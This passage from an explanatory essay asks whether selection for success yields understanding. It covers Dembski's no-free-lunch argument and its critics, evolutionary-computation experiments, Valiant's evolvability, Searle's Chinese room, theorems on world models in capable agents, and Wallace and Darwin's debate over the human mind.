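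Dembski, an American mathematician, is a leading advocate of *intelligent design*, the view that some features of living things could only have come from an intelligent agent. In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), he used the theorem to argue against natural selection. Häggström sets out the argument as a dilemma. If fitness is scattered among DNA sequences in the way the theorem assumes, natural selection does no better than blind search, which could never have found anything as complicated as an animal. If it is not, an intelligent designer must have arranged it. Dembski therefore thinks that when an evolutionary search seems to produce something complex without being given the information for it, the information was "front-loaded, smuggled in, or hidden from view". He is right about Weasel, because Dawkins typed in the target sentence.

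Dembski later developed a version that does not depend on averaging over all problems and that accounts for the difficulty of finding a good search. He illustrates it with a die in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (2012), an article for Evolution News and Views. You want a 6, which the die gives you with probability 1/6. A machine would give you a 6 with probability 1/2, and each other number with probability 1/10. But there are five more machines like it, each favouring a different number, and you must first find the right one. If you choose a machine at random, the chance of choosing the right one and getting a 6 from it is 1/6 × 1/2, or 1/12. Dembski concludes that looking for a better search has made things worse.

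His sum leaves out the chance that one of the wrong machines gives you a 6 anyway, which is 5/6 × 1/10, or another 1/12. The total is 1/6, the same as for the die alone, so a machine chosen at random neither helps nor hurts. That is still enough for Dembski's main point, and the mathematics behind it is sound. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves more generally that the proportion of search strategies that gain at least *b* bits over the baseline is no greater than 2⁻*ᵇ*. The chance of gaining Weasel's 133 bits by choosing a strategy at random is therefore less than one in 10³⁹.

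In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, Dembski introduces a 2025 monograph that presents the conservation of information as a law of nature. He holds that search only redistributes existing information. If someone answers that the environment supplied the information, he asks where the environment got it, and traces the question back to the Big Bang. His argument is close to Locke's, but it concerns information, measured in bits, where Locke's concerns perfections.

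### Structure without a designer

Häggström answers the first half of the dilemma by pointing out that people survive mutations. Every child is born with dozens of new ones. If fitness were scattered at random among DNA sequences, changing a single letter would be as disastrous as assembling a whole new genome by chance, and none of us would be alive. In reality, similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which he calls *clustering*, and this makes a search by small steps worthwhile. Felsenstein adds that if Dembski were right, bacteria could evolve antibiotic resistance only by sheer accident, yet Dembski accepts that they evolve it by Darwinian means.

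Fitness could be clustered simply because most parts of the world have little effect on one another, without anyone having arranged it. A mutation that alters the pigment of your eye does not normally interact with one that alters a bone in your toe, so two changes that each help will usually help together. A combination lock, by contrast, stays shut even when three of its four digits are right. People have to design locks carefully to make them work this way, and even then they sometimes fail. As Felsenstein puts it, "The world we live in is not encrypted." On this view, fitness would need a special explanation only if it were scattered.

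Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, try to measure how much the selection criterion contributes. They imagine an organism with a sequence of 1,000 DNA letters. It has 3,000 neighbours that differ from it by one letter, and in each generation it changes to the fittest neighbour if that neighbour is fitter than it is. After one generation it will have the best possible sequence if it started with that sequence or one of that sequence's neighbours, so it is 3,001 times as likely to find the best sequence as a single random draw is. English also ran simulations in which fitness was completely random, and the organism typically got stuck at a sequence fitter than 99.98 per cent of all others.

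These two results are weaker than they look, because the organism examined 3,001 sequences to make one move. Drawing 3,001 sequences at random would give about the same chance of including the best one, and the best of those draws would also beat about 99.97 per cent of all sequences. The no-free-lunch theorem predicts this for random fitness. Almost all of the organism's advantage over random drawing comes from structure in the landscape. On a smooth surface, where every sequence except the best has a fitter neighbour closer to the top, the organism reaches the top from any of 1.2 × 10¹⁰⁷ starting points in 49 moves, examining about 150,000 sequences.

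*Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015) quotes Dembski's colleague Winston Ewert agreeing that ordinary physics should make fitness somewhat smoother than chance would, and that this is a source of information. He doubts that it is enough to account for biology, but admits that he has no proof. Nobody has calculated from physics how smooth the path to an eye is, either. But given his concession, the argument no longer depends on the theorem. It depends on how often small changes help, and the evidence on that from mutation, breeding and drug resistance favours the biologists.

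Dembski's question about where the environment got its information has a simpler answer than he allows. Felsenstein wrote in *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) that in Dembski's picture natural selection transfers information from the fitness surface into the genes rather than creating it. One can accept that. In Felsenstein's example, four variants of a gene, with A, C, G or T at one position, start out equally common, and C raises fitness by 10 per cent. He calculates that after 84 generations 99.9 per cent of the population will have C, which removes nearly all of the initial two bits of uncertainty. C's advantage was already a fact about chemistry and the surroundings, and no mind had to know it for selection to act on it.

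Felsenstein and English leave it to cosmologists to explain why the laws of physics make landscapes smooth. Dembski's argument doesn't explain this either, because it assumes that all possible landscapes are equally likely unless somebody chose among them, and we have no reason to think that. Häggström points out that uniform distributions are seldom good models of what natural laws produce. Someone choosing among six unmarked machines can reasonably pick each with equal probability, but nobody has shown that the world came about by a similar draw.

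### Ashby's chess-player

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, addressed much the same objection in 1952. His article *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* argues that a machine can play better than its designer. He was disputing an old principle, which he traced to Descartes, that an effect cannot contain more than its cause. If the principle holds for skill, a machine can play no better than its designer. The designer gives the machine a source of random variation and a way of keeping whatever leads to wins. Neither requires the designer to know which moves are good.

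The Weasel calculation shows why this works. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit. Over a million games, the machine could receive up to a million bits about which ways of playing succeed. The designer need not have known any of them and only has to recognise checkmate. DeepMind's AlphaZero supported Ashby's argument in 2017. It started from the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. In a match of 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 and lost none.

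Dembski could reply that the good moves were already implicit in the rules, so AlphaZero created no information. The theorems of geometry are implicit in Euclid's axioms in the same sense, but people who know the axioms still have to find them. *War of the Weasels* gives an example without an opponent. It describes an evolutionary algorithm with no built-in target, applied to *Steiner's problem*, which asks for the shortest network of lines joining a set of points. For the four corners of a square with sides of length 1, the two diagonals form a network of length 2.83, but a network with two extra junctions inside the square has a length of 2.73. The selection criterion rewards short, connected networks and doesn't specify extra junctions, so the programmer can write it in one line without knowing the answer.

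So a search can find solutions unknown to whoever wrote its selection criterion, provided that testing a candidate is easier than designing one. It isn't guaranteed to find them.

### Rewarding the steps

Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues tested how much the intermediate rewards matter in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003). They used Avida, software in which short computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. The ancestral program could copy itself but not do any logic. The hardest task that earned extra processing time was EQU, which compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they agree. The programs' only logical instruction was NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write to perform EQU had 19 instructions.

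In one set of runs, organisms earned rewards for performing the logic function EQU and eight simpler functions, with larger rewards for harder functions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another set, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of 50. The two sets differed only in which functions earned rewards. The organisms in both mutated in the same way and could in principle have reached the same programs.

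Lenski and colleagues chose to reward functions simpler than EQU, but they did not pick those functions because they lead to it. The nine rewarded functions are all the logical operations on one or two inputs, except trivial ones and duplicates with the inputs swapped. EQU also evolved when the researchers withheld rewards for some of the simpler functions, so no particular one was essential. Populations reached EQU by different routes, some of which included mutations that were harmful when they first occurred. The experiment shows that a complex ability can evolve where selection favors many simpler ones, but it cannot show whether selection favored the simpler steps to any particular ability in nature.

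Rewarding progress towards a goal can also prevent a search from reaching it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm varied the small neural networks that steered the robots. In their hard maze, several dead ends lie near the exit in a straight line, and the correct route first leads away from it. Selecting for closeness to the exit, the obvious criterion, favoured robots that drove into a dead end and stayed there.

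Lehman and Stanley compared selecting robots for closeness to the maze's exit with *novelty search*, which ignores the exit and favours robots that finish far from where earlier robots finished. They ran each method 40 times, testing up to 250,000 robots per run. Selecting for closeness produced a robot that solved the maze in 3 of its runs, and novelty search did so in 39. Selecting at random succeeded in 4, so selecting for closeness did no better than chance.

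Novelty search worked partly because the maze was enclosed. Once robots had ended up in all the easy places, the only new places to reach were further along the route. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, letting robots wander off indefinitely, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The experimenters had also defined novelty as a new final position rather than, say, a new pattern of wheel movements. Novelty is still a selection criterion, and it needs an environment in which unusual behaviour tends to lead somewhere useful.

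### Valiant's limits on what selection can reach

These experiments raise the general question of which abilities selection can reach in the time available. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave this question a mathematical form in *Evolvability* (2009). He supposes that each situation an organism may meet has a best response, and he calls the rule that always gives that response the *ideal function*. The organism's own rule scores 1 if it always agrees with the ideal function, −1 if it always disagrees, and something in between otherwise.

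In each generation, the organism's rule has a limited number of mutants, each scored on a limited number of situations. Selection takes one of the mutants that score noticeably better than the current rule, or a roughly neutral one if none does. Valiant calls a class of ideal functions *evolvable* if this process reliably gets close to any function in the class, with the number of generations, mutants and situations growing no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Selection depends only on the scores, without any information about the right response in a particular situation.

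Suppose that an animal should flee exactly when it both hears rustling and smells a predator, and that all four combinations of sound and smell are equally common. An animal that always flees is right a quarter of the time and scores −0.5. A mutant that flees whenever it hears rustling is right three quarters of the time and scores 0.5. A second mutation, which makes the animal flee only if it also smells a predator, raises the score to 1, so selection favors both mutations. Valiant proved that rules that require every feature in some set to be present are evolvable when all combinations of features are equally common.

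Now suppose the animal ought to flee when exactly one of the two signs is present. Always fleeing scores 0, and so does fleeing whenever there is rustling. No partial version of the rule does better than chance. This rule is an example of *parity*, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of the features in some set are present. Valiant showed that parity functions are not evolvable in this setting, whatever form the organism's rules take. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible parity rules, and any rule the organism has will typically score within about 10⁻¹⁵ of zero against a randomly chosen one. Detecting a difference that small would take about 10³⁰ situations. Gradient descent has similar trouble, because the slope of the loss averages over many examples and barely depends on which parity rule is correct.

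Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives an equation whose unknowns are whether each feature belongs to the set, and a little over 100 examples are usually enough to solve for all of them. Selection fails because a score leaves out most of the information in the examples. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that the functions that can evolve in Valiant's sense are exactly those a learner could learn by asking only how closely its guesses match the truth on average.

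Valiant's theorem limits what selection can build into an organism directly, but not what the organism can then learn for itself. Humans can work out parity rules even though no ancestor inherited one, so selection must have produced this ability indirectly, through a more general ability to reason. We can't use the theorem to determine whether that general ability was evolvable, because nobody knows how to write "reasons well" as an ideal function. But the theorem does suggest looking for a series of partial abilities, each of which already helped.

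### How a criterion can bear on understanding

A selection criterion can reward understanding directly. Teachers ask pupils to explain why something happens, and engineers could similarly give a model a higher reward for correctly explaining how training produced one of its habits. But the teacher marks only what the pupil writes. If a memorised answer reads the same as one the pupil understands, the criterion cannot favour understanding, and it may favour a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. Harder and less familiar questions help, because memorised answers are less likely to fit them.

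A selection criterion can also reward something that requires understanding. A criterion for repairing unfamiliar machines need not include explanations, but a mechanic who knows how engines work will do better than one who has memorised a list of faults. Whether the task requires understanding depends on how varied it is. If the same ten faults keep coming back, the list is enough and is easier to acquire. Judging by the EQU experiment, a little understanding must also already improve the score, or selection may never produce much of it.

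If the selection criterion does not reward understanding, understanding arises only by chance or as a by-product of something else. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that some human abilities went beyond anything selection could have favoured. An ability that the criterion ignores can still appear. When Lehman and Stanley stopped rewarding closeness to the exit of a maze, their search found a way through. But the criterion does not preserve or correct such an ability for its own sake.

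Natural selection cannot have shaped our ancestors' brains by directly rewarding an understanding of natural selection. Nobody explained it well until the nineteenth century, tens of thousands of years after brains capable of doing so had evolved. The ability to understand it must have come from selection for something else, or from luck. Pretraining comes closer to rewarding such understanding directly, because the text a language model learns to predict includes descriptions of how engineers train such models, but the loss measures only how well the model predicts the words.

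## Whether selection for success produces understanding

"Understanding" can mean at least three different abilities, which baking bread can illustrate. Someone who follows a recipe exactly can make a good loaf every day, which is *competent behaviour*. A baker with a *world model*, an internal structure she can use to predict the results of her actions, also knows what would happen if she used half the yeast or left the dough somewhere cold. An *explanation* adds why the dough rises. Yeast is alive and gives off carbon dioxide as it feeds, and the stretchy dough traps the gas. Anyone who knows this can answer questions about cases no baker has tried, and can see why baking powder, which isn't alive, also makes dough rise. The physicist David Deutsch calls this kind of knowledge explanatory.

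Selection based only on results favours competent behaviour. Whether it also produces systems that can predict and explain their results presumably depends on how varied their tasks are. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out when success requires more than following a fixed procedure.

### Reasons that nobody represents

Dennett uses the term *free-floating rationales* for reasons that nobody represented, such as those behind the caddis fly larva's food sieve. The inventor of a modern lobster trap, by contrast, explained the reasons for its design in a patent application. But Dennett allows that some features of lobster traps may have come from centuries of trial and error by trap-makers who didn't know why the features worked, so human tools can also have free-floating rationales.

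Many animals fall between the larva and the inventor, and their behaviour is hard to describe. Some observers credit them with more comprehension than they need, and others react by crediting them with too little. Dennett attributes this partly to our lack of everyday words for half-understood near-beliefs. The same difficulty arises with children. A three-year-old who can count four biscuits but not eleven understands numbers to some extent, and there is no good way to say exactly when she starts to.

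Dennett gives two arguments that comprehension builds up gradually out of competences. The first is that many computing devices now discriminate, predict and analyse, and as this competence "grows and grows", it becomes less convincing to insist that it involves no comprehension at all. The second starts from cells, whose protein machines copy, proofread, cut and carry without understanding anything. Every other ability of living things is made of parts like these, and Dennett asks why comprehension should be "the lone exception".

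The argument from the cell removes a reason to think that comprehension must arrive all at once, but it leaves open how much comprehension goes with a given competence. Pocket calculators have become much faster since the 1970s, and nobody thinks they understand division any better. A child who understands division can also share out sweets, notice that an answer is far too big, and say what the remainder means. If Dennett is right that growing competence brings comprehension, the competence has to extend to a wider range of tasks, not just become faster at one.

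### Searle's room

The philosopher John Searle denied that any amount of such competence is enough for understanding. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He finds the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so following the rules cannot be enough for understanding.

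One reply is that Searle is only part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But if he could do this, his head would contain two sets of abilities with almost no connection between them, and it isn't obvious that he could tell, when thinking in English, whether he understood Chinese.

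Another reply gives the system cameras and limbs, so that it produces the symbol for rain when it rains. Searle said that a camera only supplies more symbols. Dennett has long objected that the story persuades us by making us picture a clerk with a book, when any rules good enough for the job would have to include an enormous amount of knowledge about the world. We may learn little about such a system from our intuitions about the clerk.

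Searle thought that brains cause understanding through their biology, much as stomachs digest food, so on his view natural selection has produced understanding but training a program might never do so. This makes it hard to see why selection would have favoured understanding. If a system without it could behave in all the same ways, understanding itself made no difference to how many offspring an animal left. It would be a by-product of the brain tissue that produced the behaviour, as the redness of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin. Searle could accept that, but then no test of behaviour can establish whether something understands in his sense. The findings in the rest of this section therefore concern world models and explanations.

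### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cyberneticist Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. Animals regulate their temperature, their blood sugar and much else, so if the title were true in its ordinary sense, selection would have produced models throughout the animal kingdom.

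The theorem is much weaker than its title, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) explains. Conant and Ashby considered regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. They showed that, under several strong assumptions, such a regulator responds to each state of the system in one fixed way, and they counted this mapping from states to responses as a model. But the mapping may give the same response to every state. For example, a shutter that stays closed keeps a darkroom dark whatever the weather, so it would count as a model of the weather even though it does not respond to changes in the weather.

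### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result closer to the claim in the old title. They start from what an agent can achieve and assume nothing about its training or internal design. The agent's environment has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. In each state it chooses between at least two actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes. They define a world model as a table of these probabilities that is accurate to within some error.

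The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such steps, or alternatives joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, written *n*.

The agent need not be perfect. Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal up to depth *n*,

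the agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − *δ*) × the best possible chance of success.

This condition is the *regret bound*, and *δ* is the agent's failure rate relative to an ideal agent. If an ideal robot would deal with the fault 80 per cent of the time and *δ* is 0.1, our robot has to deal with it at least 72 per cent of the time.

Suppose an observer wants to get the table out of such an agent, and doesn't know that pressing a sticky button opens a door with probability 0.7. She gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: press the button ten times and have the door open at most *r* times, or press it ten times and have the door open more than *r* times. Each alternative begins with a different move, so the agent's first move reveals which one it is trying for.

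When *r* is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 0.65, so a good agent chooses "more". When *r* is 7, the probability of more than seven openings is 0.38, so a good agent chooses "at most". The observer can work out from this switch that the button's probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the switch comes at 70 and narrows the range to 0.694 to 0.704. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, she can fill in the whole table without looking inside the agent.

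Imperfection blurs the switch. If *δ* is 0.4, the agent is free to choose the worse alternative whenever it is at least 60 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. With ten presses this happens only when *r* is 7, so the switch may come at 7 or at 8. In general, if *p* is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

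For the button, with *δ* at 0.2, this guaranteed limit falls from 0.24 at depth 10 to 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.02 at depth 1,000. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it maintains the same relative success rate on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because the limit can exceed the probability of the event. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit at depth 100 is about 0.005, five times that probability, so the agent need not have learned that the outcome ever occurs.

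Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need such a table. To open the door on the next move, an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal. Their theorem also gives no reason to think the cuckoo chick has a model of nests, since the chick has only one routine and uses it for only one purpose.

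They also tried the method on trained agents, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Some biologists have proposed special pressures, such as uncertain food or a complicated social life, to explain how human reasoning evolved. Richens and colleagues suggest that these may be unnecessary. If animals often had to choose between routes to different goals, and a wrong choice could kill them, selection would have favoured world models anyway. This would explain how selection for success could produce one kind of understanding. However, their theorem is about agents that already succeed at many goals. It doesn't show that selection tends to produce such agents, and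 most lineages have done well as specialists.

### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues point out that they have shown that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. The observer has to design the goals and do the calculations. The goals also come close to testing for the probabilities directly. If an agent reliably bets the right way on seven openings in ten, its bets effectively reveal how sticky the button is. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) describes success at this class of goals as equivalent to modelling the individual probabilities.

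The table leaves out some causes. Suppose two lamps in a room always light up together, either because the first triggers the second or because the second triggers the first. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which is true. But if someone might cut the wire to one of the lamps, the agent would need to know. In 2024 Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. So coping with new goals requires knowing what would follow from one's actions, and coping with new environments also requires some of the knowledge that answers "why" questions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes, however, that the causal theorem does not show that the agent represents the model internally in any particular way, or at all.

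Several researchers examined the theorem's assumptions in 2026. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and cannot always see what state they are in. Allowing random choices requires *δ* to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives does at least half as well as possible, whatever it knows. Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of allowing hidden states, which is that an optimal agent must still "know" the probabilities even if all states look the same to it.

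In such a world, the agent can do no better than wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough, and only its first move, the bet, depends on the probabilities. It may also achieve the goal without being able to tell, because the goal refers to states it cannot see. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The conclusion that capable agents must have world models therefore depends on which capabilities we require.

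Another problem is that hardly any agent meets the regret bound on long goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, no fixed *δ* below 1 holds for it at every depth. A possible reason is that small shortfalls multiply. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible on each step does only about 37 per cent as well on a hundred steps in a row.

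Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose success depends on that transition alone. Where the agent does well on these goals, the transition's probability can be estimated from its choices more accurately than the original theorem guarantees. For the sticky button, with *n* at 10 and *δ* at 0.05, the error is at most 0.06 instead of 0.22. Where it does not do well, any model that fits its behaviour must be noticeably wrong. An online shopping agent, for example, may have an accurate model of logging in and checking out but a completely mistaken one of pages it never needs. However, the procedure needs the true probability to check the estimate against, so it can confirm that an agent has learned something only if the tester already knows it.

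Other researchers have looked inside agents trained by reinforcement learning without an explicit model of their environment. Many such agents estimate how much reward to expect from each action, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which one can recover how the environment works from these estimates. It also reports evidence that agents that perform better have more accurate implicit models. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) tests "what if" questions in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The experimenters changed one feature of a situation, held everything else fixed, and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed. They concluded that after long training the estimates contained a world model, although the training did not explicitly require one. But an estimate of reward is a single number,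 and it can change in the right direction because the agent has learned what is valuable, even if the agent does not predict what will happen next.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A world model can be accurate without containing an explanation. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Newton's law of gravitation explains why the orbit has that shape, and also applies to tides and falling stones. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's law.

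The network predicted the paths of planets very accurately. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet, and had it predict the force in other cases. Many different rules fit a few examples, so a network's predictions for other cases show which rules it tends to follow. If what it had learned was organised around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly. Its predictions were wrong, and the researchers found that the formula that fitted them best was nonsensical.

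This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem is about agents that pursue many goals and the orbit network took no actions. By their definition, the network comes close to having a world model, since it accurately predicts what happens next. But it had no explanation that it could apply to a new question. This matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks whose extrapolations fitted the true model better were also better at learning new tasks that depended on that model.

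The training rewarded only correct positions, so it did not favour Newton's formula over any other way of getting them right. Newton, by contrast, was trying to explain both the moon's motion and falling objects on Earth with one law. The experiment is good evidence that a network can succeed at one kind of prediction without learning the explanation behind it, but weaker evidence about networks that have to succeed at many kinds.

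### The same skull from two networks

Networks can also produce the same output from very different internal structures. Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures, each drawn by a small network that turned the coordinates of every point into a shade. The site offered randomly altered versions of a picture, and visitors chose the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, which other visitors could then continue breeding. The process had no overall target, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

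In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and it produced an effectively identical image. They then varied individual weights in each network. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye and leave the rest of the face intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to the parts of a face. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of structure a *fractured entangled representation*.

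Both networks draw the skull equally well, but only the evolved one has an internal structure that would help answer a "what if" question, such as what the skull would look like with its mouth open. This may be because of how each network was produced. Every ancestor of the evolved skull had to appeal to someone as a picture, so general features such as symmetry could become established early and later changes could build on them. Gradient descent had the finished skull as its target from the start, and any weights that reproduced the shades were good enough. The difference resembles that between novelty search and rewarding closeness to the exit of a maze, which Lehman and Stanley, two of Kumar's co-authors, compared in their experiments.

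But Picbreeder's selection was not blind, since its visitors knew what faces look like. The comparison also used small networks that each had to draw only one picture. If training had required a thousand faces, some with open mouths and some with closed ones, a weight that moved the mouth would have helped gradient descent fit them. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same fault, but the skulls alone can't establish it.

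### An algorithm whose main ideas came from a model

By late 2026, AI systems were producing mathematics they could not have memorised, because nobody had done it before. One result concerns a problem that computer scientists had worked on for decades. Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the price of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is the *minimum spanning tree*. An easy way to find it is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, adding each one unless its two towns are already connected. For three towns with links priced 1, 2 and 3, you take the first two and skip the third.

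Sorting *m* links by price takes time that grows somewhat faster than *m*. It was not known whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could find the tree in time proportional to *m*, about as long as it takes to read the prices. A 1995 algorithm did this on average by making random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one without random choices that was slower than the target by a factor that grows so slowly it never exceeds 4 in practice. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm that they could prove was as fast as any algorithm without random choices could be, apart from a constant factor, but they did not know how fast that was.

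On 23 November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song answered the question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* by proving that a number of price comparisons proportional to *m* is always enough to find the tree, as Zadeh (2026) summarises in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Combined with Pettie and Ramachandran's earlier work, this shows that their 2002 algorithm also runs in time proportional to *m*.

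In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They describe their own intellectual intervention as minimal. They checked the work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson, a computer scientist, mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

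The result is evidence about explanation as well as competence. The orbit network produced only numbers, but Astra produced ideas for a proof that explains why the number of comparisons stays low for every possible network of towns. Others could also rework these ideas, as one would expect of an explanation. The first explicit figure after the proof was 944 comparisons per link. Zadeh adapted part of the argument to bring this figure below 5.824, and also proved that some networks require more than 1.641.

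Even if the ideas explain something, the model that produced them may not have understood them. We usually test a student's understanding by asking questions that the written answer doesn't cover. Moshkovitz did something like this in October 2026, after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions to certain problems. She had worked on the conjecture for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces her messages. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and complained that it relied on earlier work without discussing why impossibility results did not stand in the way. When she asked an earlier Astra model what a central part of the construction guaranteed, it put together a reasonable answer from claims scattered through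 the paper.

Searle would have called this more symbol manipulation. On Dennett's view it counts as some comprehension, since the model could pick out what mattered in a long argument and restate it for someone who was stuck. But the paper also shows that a correct proof can be a poor explanation. A computer had checked the proof, but according to Aaronson, apparently no human yet understood it or almost any of the other results. A proof checker accepts a baffling proof as readily as a clear one, so selecting for proofs that pass will not by itself produce clear ones. In the spanning tree case, Khanna, Putterman and Song supplied much of the clarity themselves.

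## How a selected mind can explain its own origin

Humans are the only established case of a selected mind that explained its own origin. Wallace and Darwin jointly announced natural selection in 1858, but Wallace later decided that it did not explain the human mind. In March 1869 he warned Darwin that a forthcoming review would limit how far the theory applied to humans. Darwin replied on 27 March, "I hope you have not murdered too completely your own & my child." When the review appeared, Darwin admired all of it except the remarks on man, which read to him as if someone else had added them, and he wrote to Wallace on 14 April, "I differ grievously from you."

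### Wallace's objection

Wallace argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that selection gives a creature only as much of any power as it needs to outdo its rivals, so selection cannot have made an organ far better than its owner required. If the surplus becomes valuable much later, he thought we should infer a mind that foresaw that use, just as we infer a breeder from a dairy cow.

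The human brain seemed to him such an organ. Taking the size of the average ape's brain as 10, he put the brains of the foraging peoples he called savages at 26 and those of Europeans at 32. He saw nothing in the foragers' lives that took much more thought than a fox or a wolf needs. The best mathematics students at Cambridge often earned more than thirty times the marks of the weakest honours students. He guessed that the gap between a good mathematician and someone who counts only to five was more than a thousand to one, yet their brains differed in size by perhaps a sixth. He concluded that selection should have given foragers a brain slightly better than an ape's, but they had one nearly as good as a philosopher's.

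Wallace thought selection could explain some mental traits. It could favour justice, because a tribe whose members treated one another justly would tend to beat a tribe of bullies. But he could not see how abstract ideas of number and form, or the idea of infinity, would have been useful to early humans. He concluded that "a superior intelligence has guided the development of man", though he admitted that some deeper natural law might be responsible instead.

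His opinion of foragers was ignorant, and skull size is a poor measure of intellect, but the objection doesn't depend on either mistake. Hunting mammoths may have taken a great deal of thought, but it didn't require calculus, which the hunters' descendants can learn.

### What early humans needed their brains for

Darwin answered in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that even the "rudest" human beings had used their minds to spread more widely than any other highly organised animal. They made weapons and traps, crossed water to neighbouring islands, and used fire to make tough or poisonous roots edible. He attributed these inventions to observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, and said he could not understand how Wallace could think a slightly improved ape's brain would have been enough.

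The American philosopher Chauncey Wright thought Wallace had overlooked language. In *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870), he pointed out that an animal passes easily from a sign to the thing it suggests, as when a dog hears its dish and thinks of dinner. A speaker has to do the reverse and find a sign that will bring a thing to someone else's mind. Wright suspected that even a little of this might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else. Since nobody knew how much it took, nobody could say that foragers had larger brains than they needed.

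Anthropologists have since described what foraging involves. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), quotes an account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon catch armadillos, which live in long burrows several feet down. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects found nowhere else. At the entrance they burn crust from old termite nests, which gives heavy smoke, and they block the other exits when smoke comes out of them. If they can't locate the animal by listening at the ground, someone pushes a knotted vine down the burrow and twirls it while the others listen for the knot. They mark the spot, lay the vine along the ground to measure the distance, and dig.

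The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans live in a *cognitive niche*. Plants and animals evolve defences over many generations, but people can work out how to overcome them much faster. Causal reasoning, cooperation and language make one another more useful. For example, a hunter who can explain a trick can trade that knowledge. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, so the benefits must have been large. His argument accounts for a general ability to reason about causes and about other people, but it doesn't yet account for mathematics.

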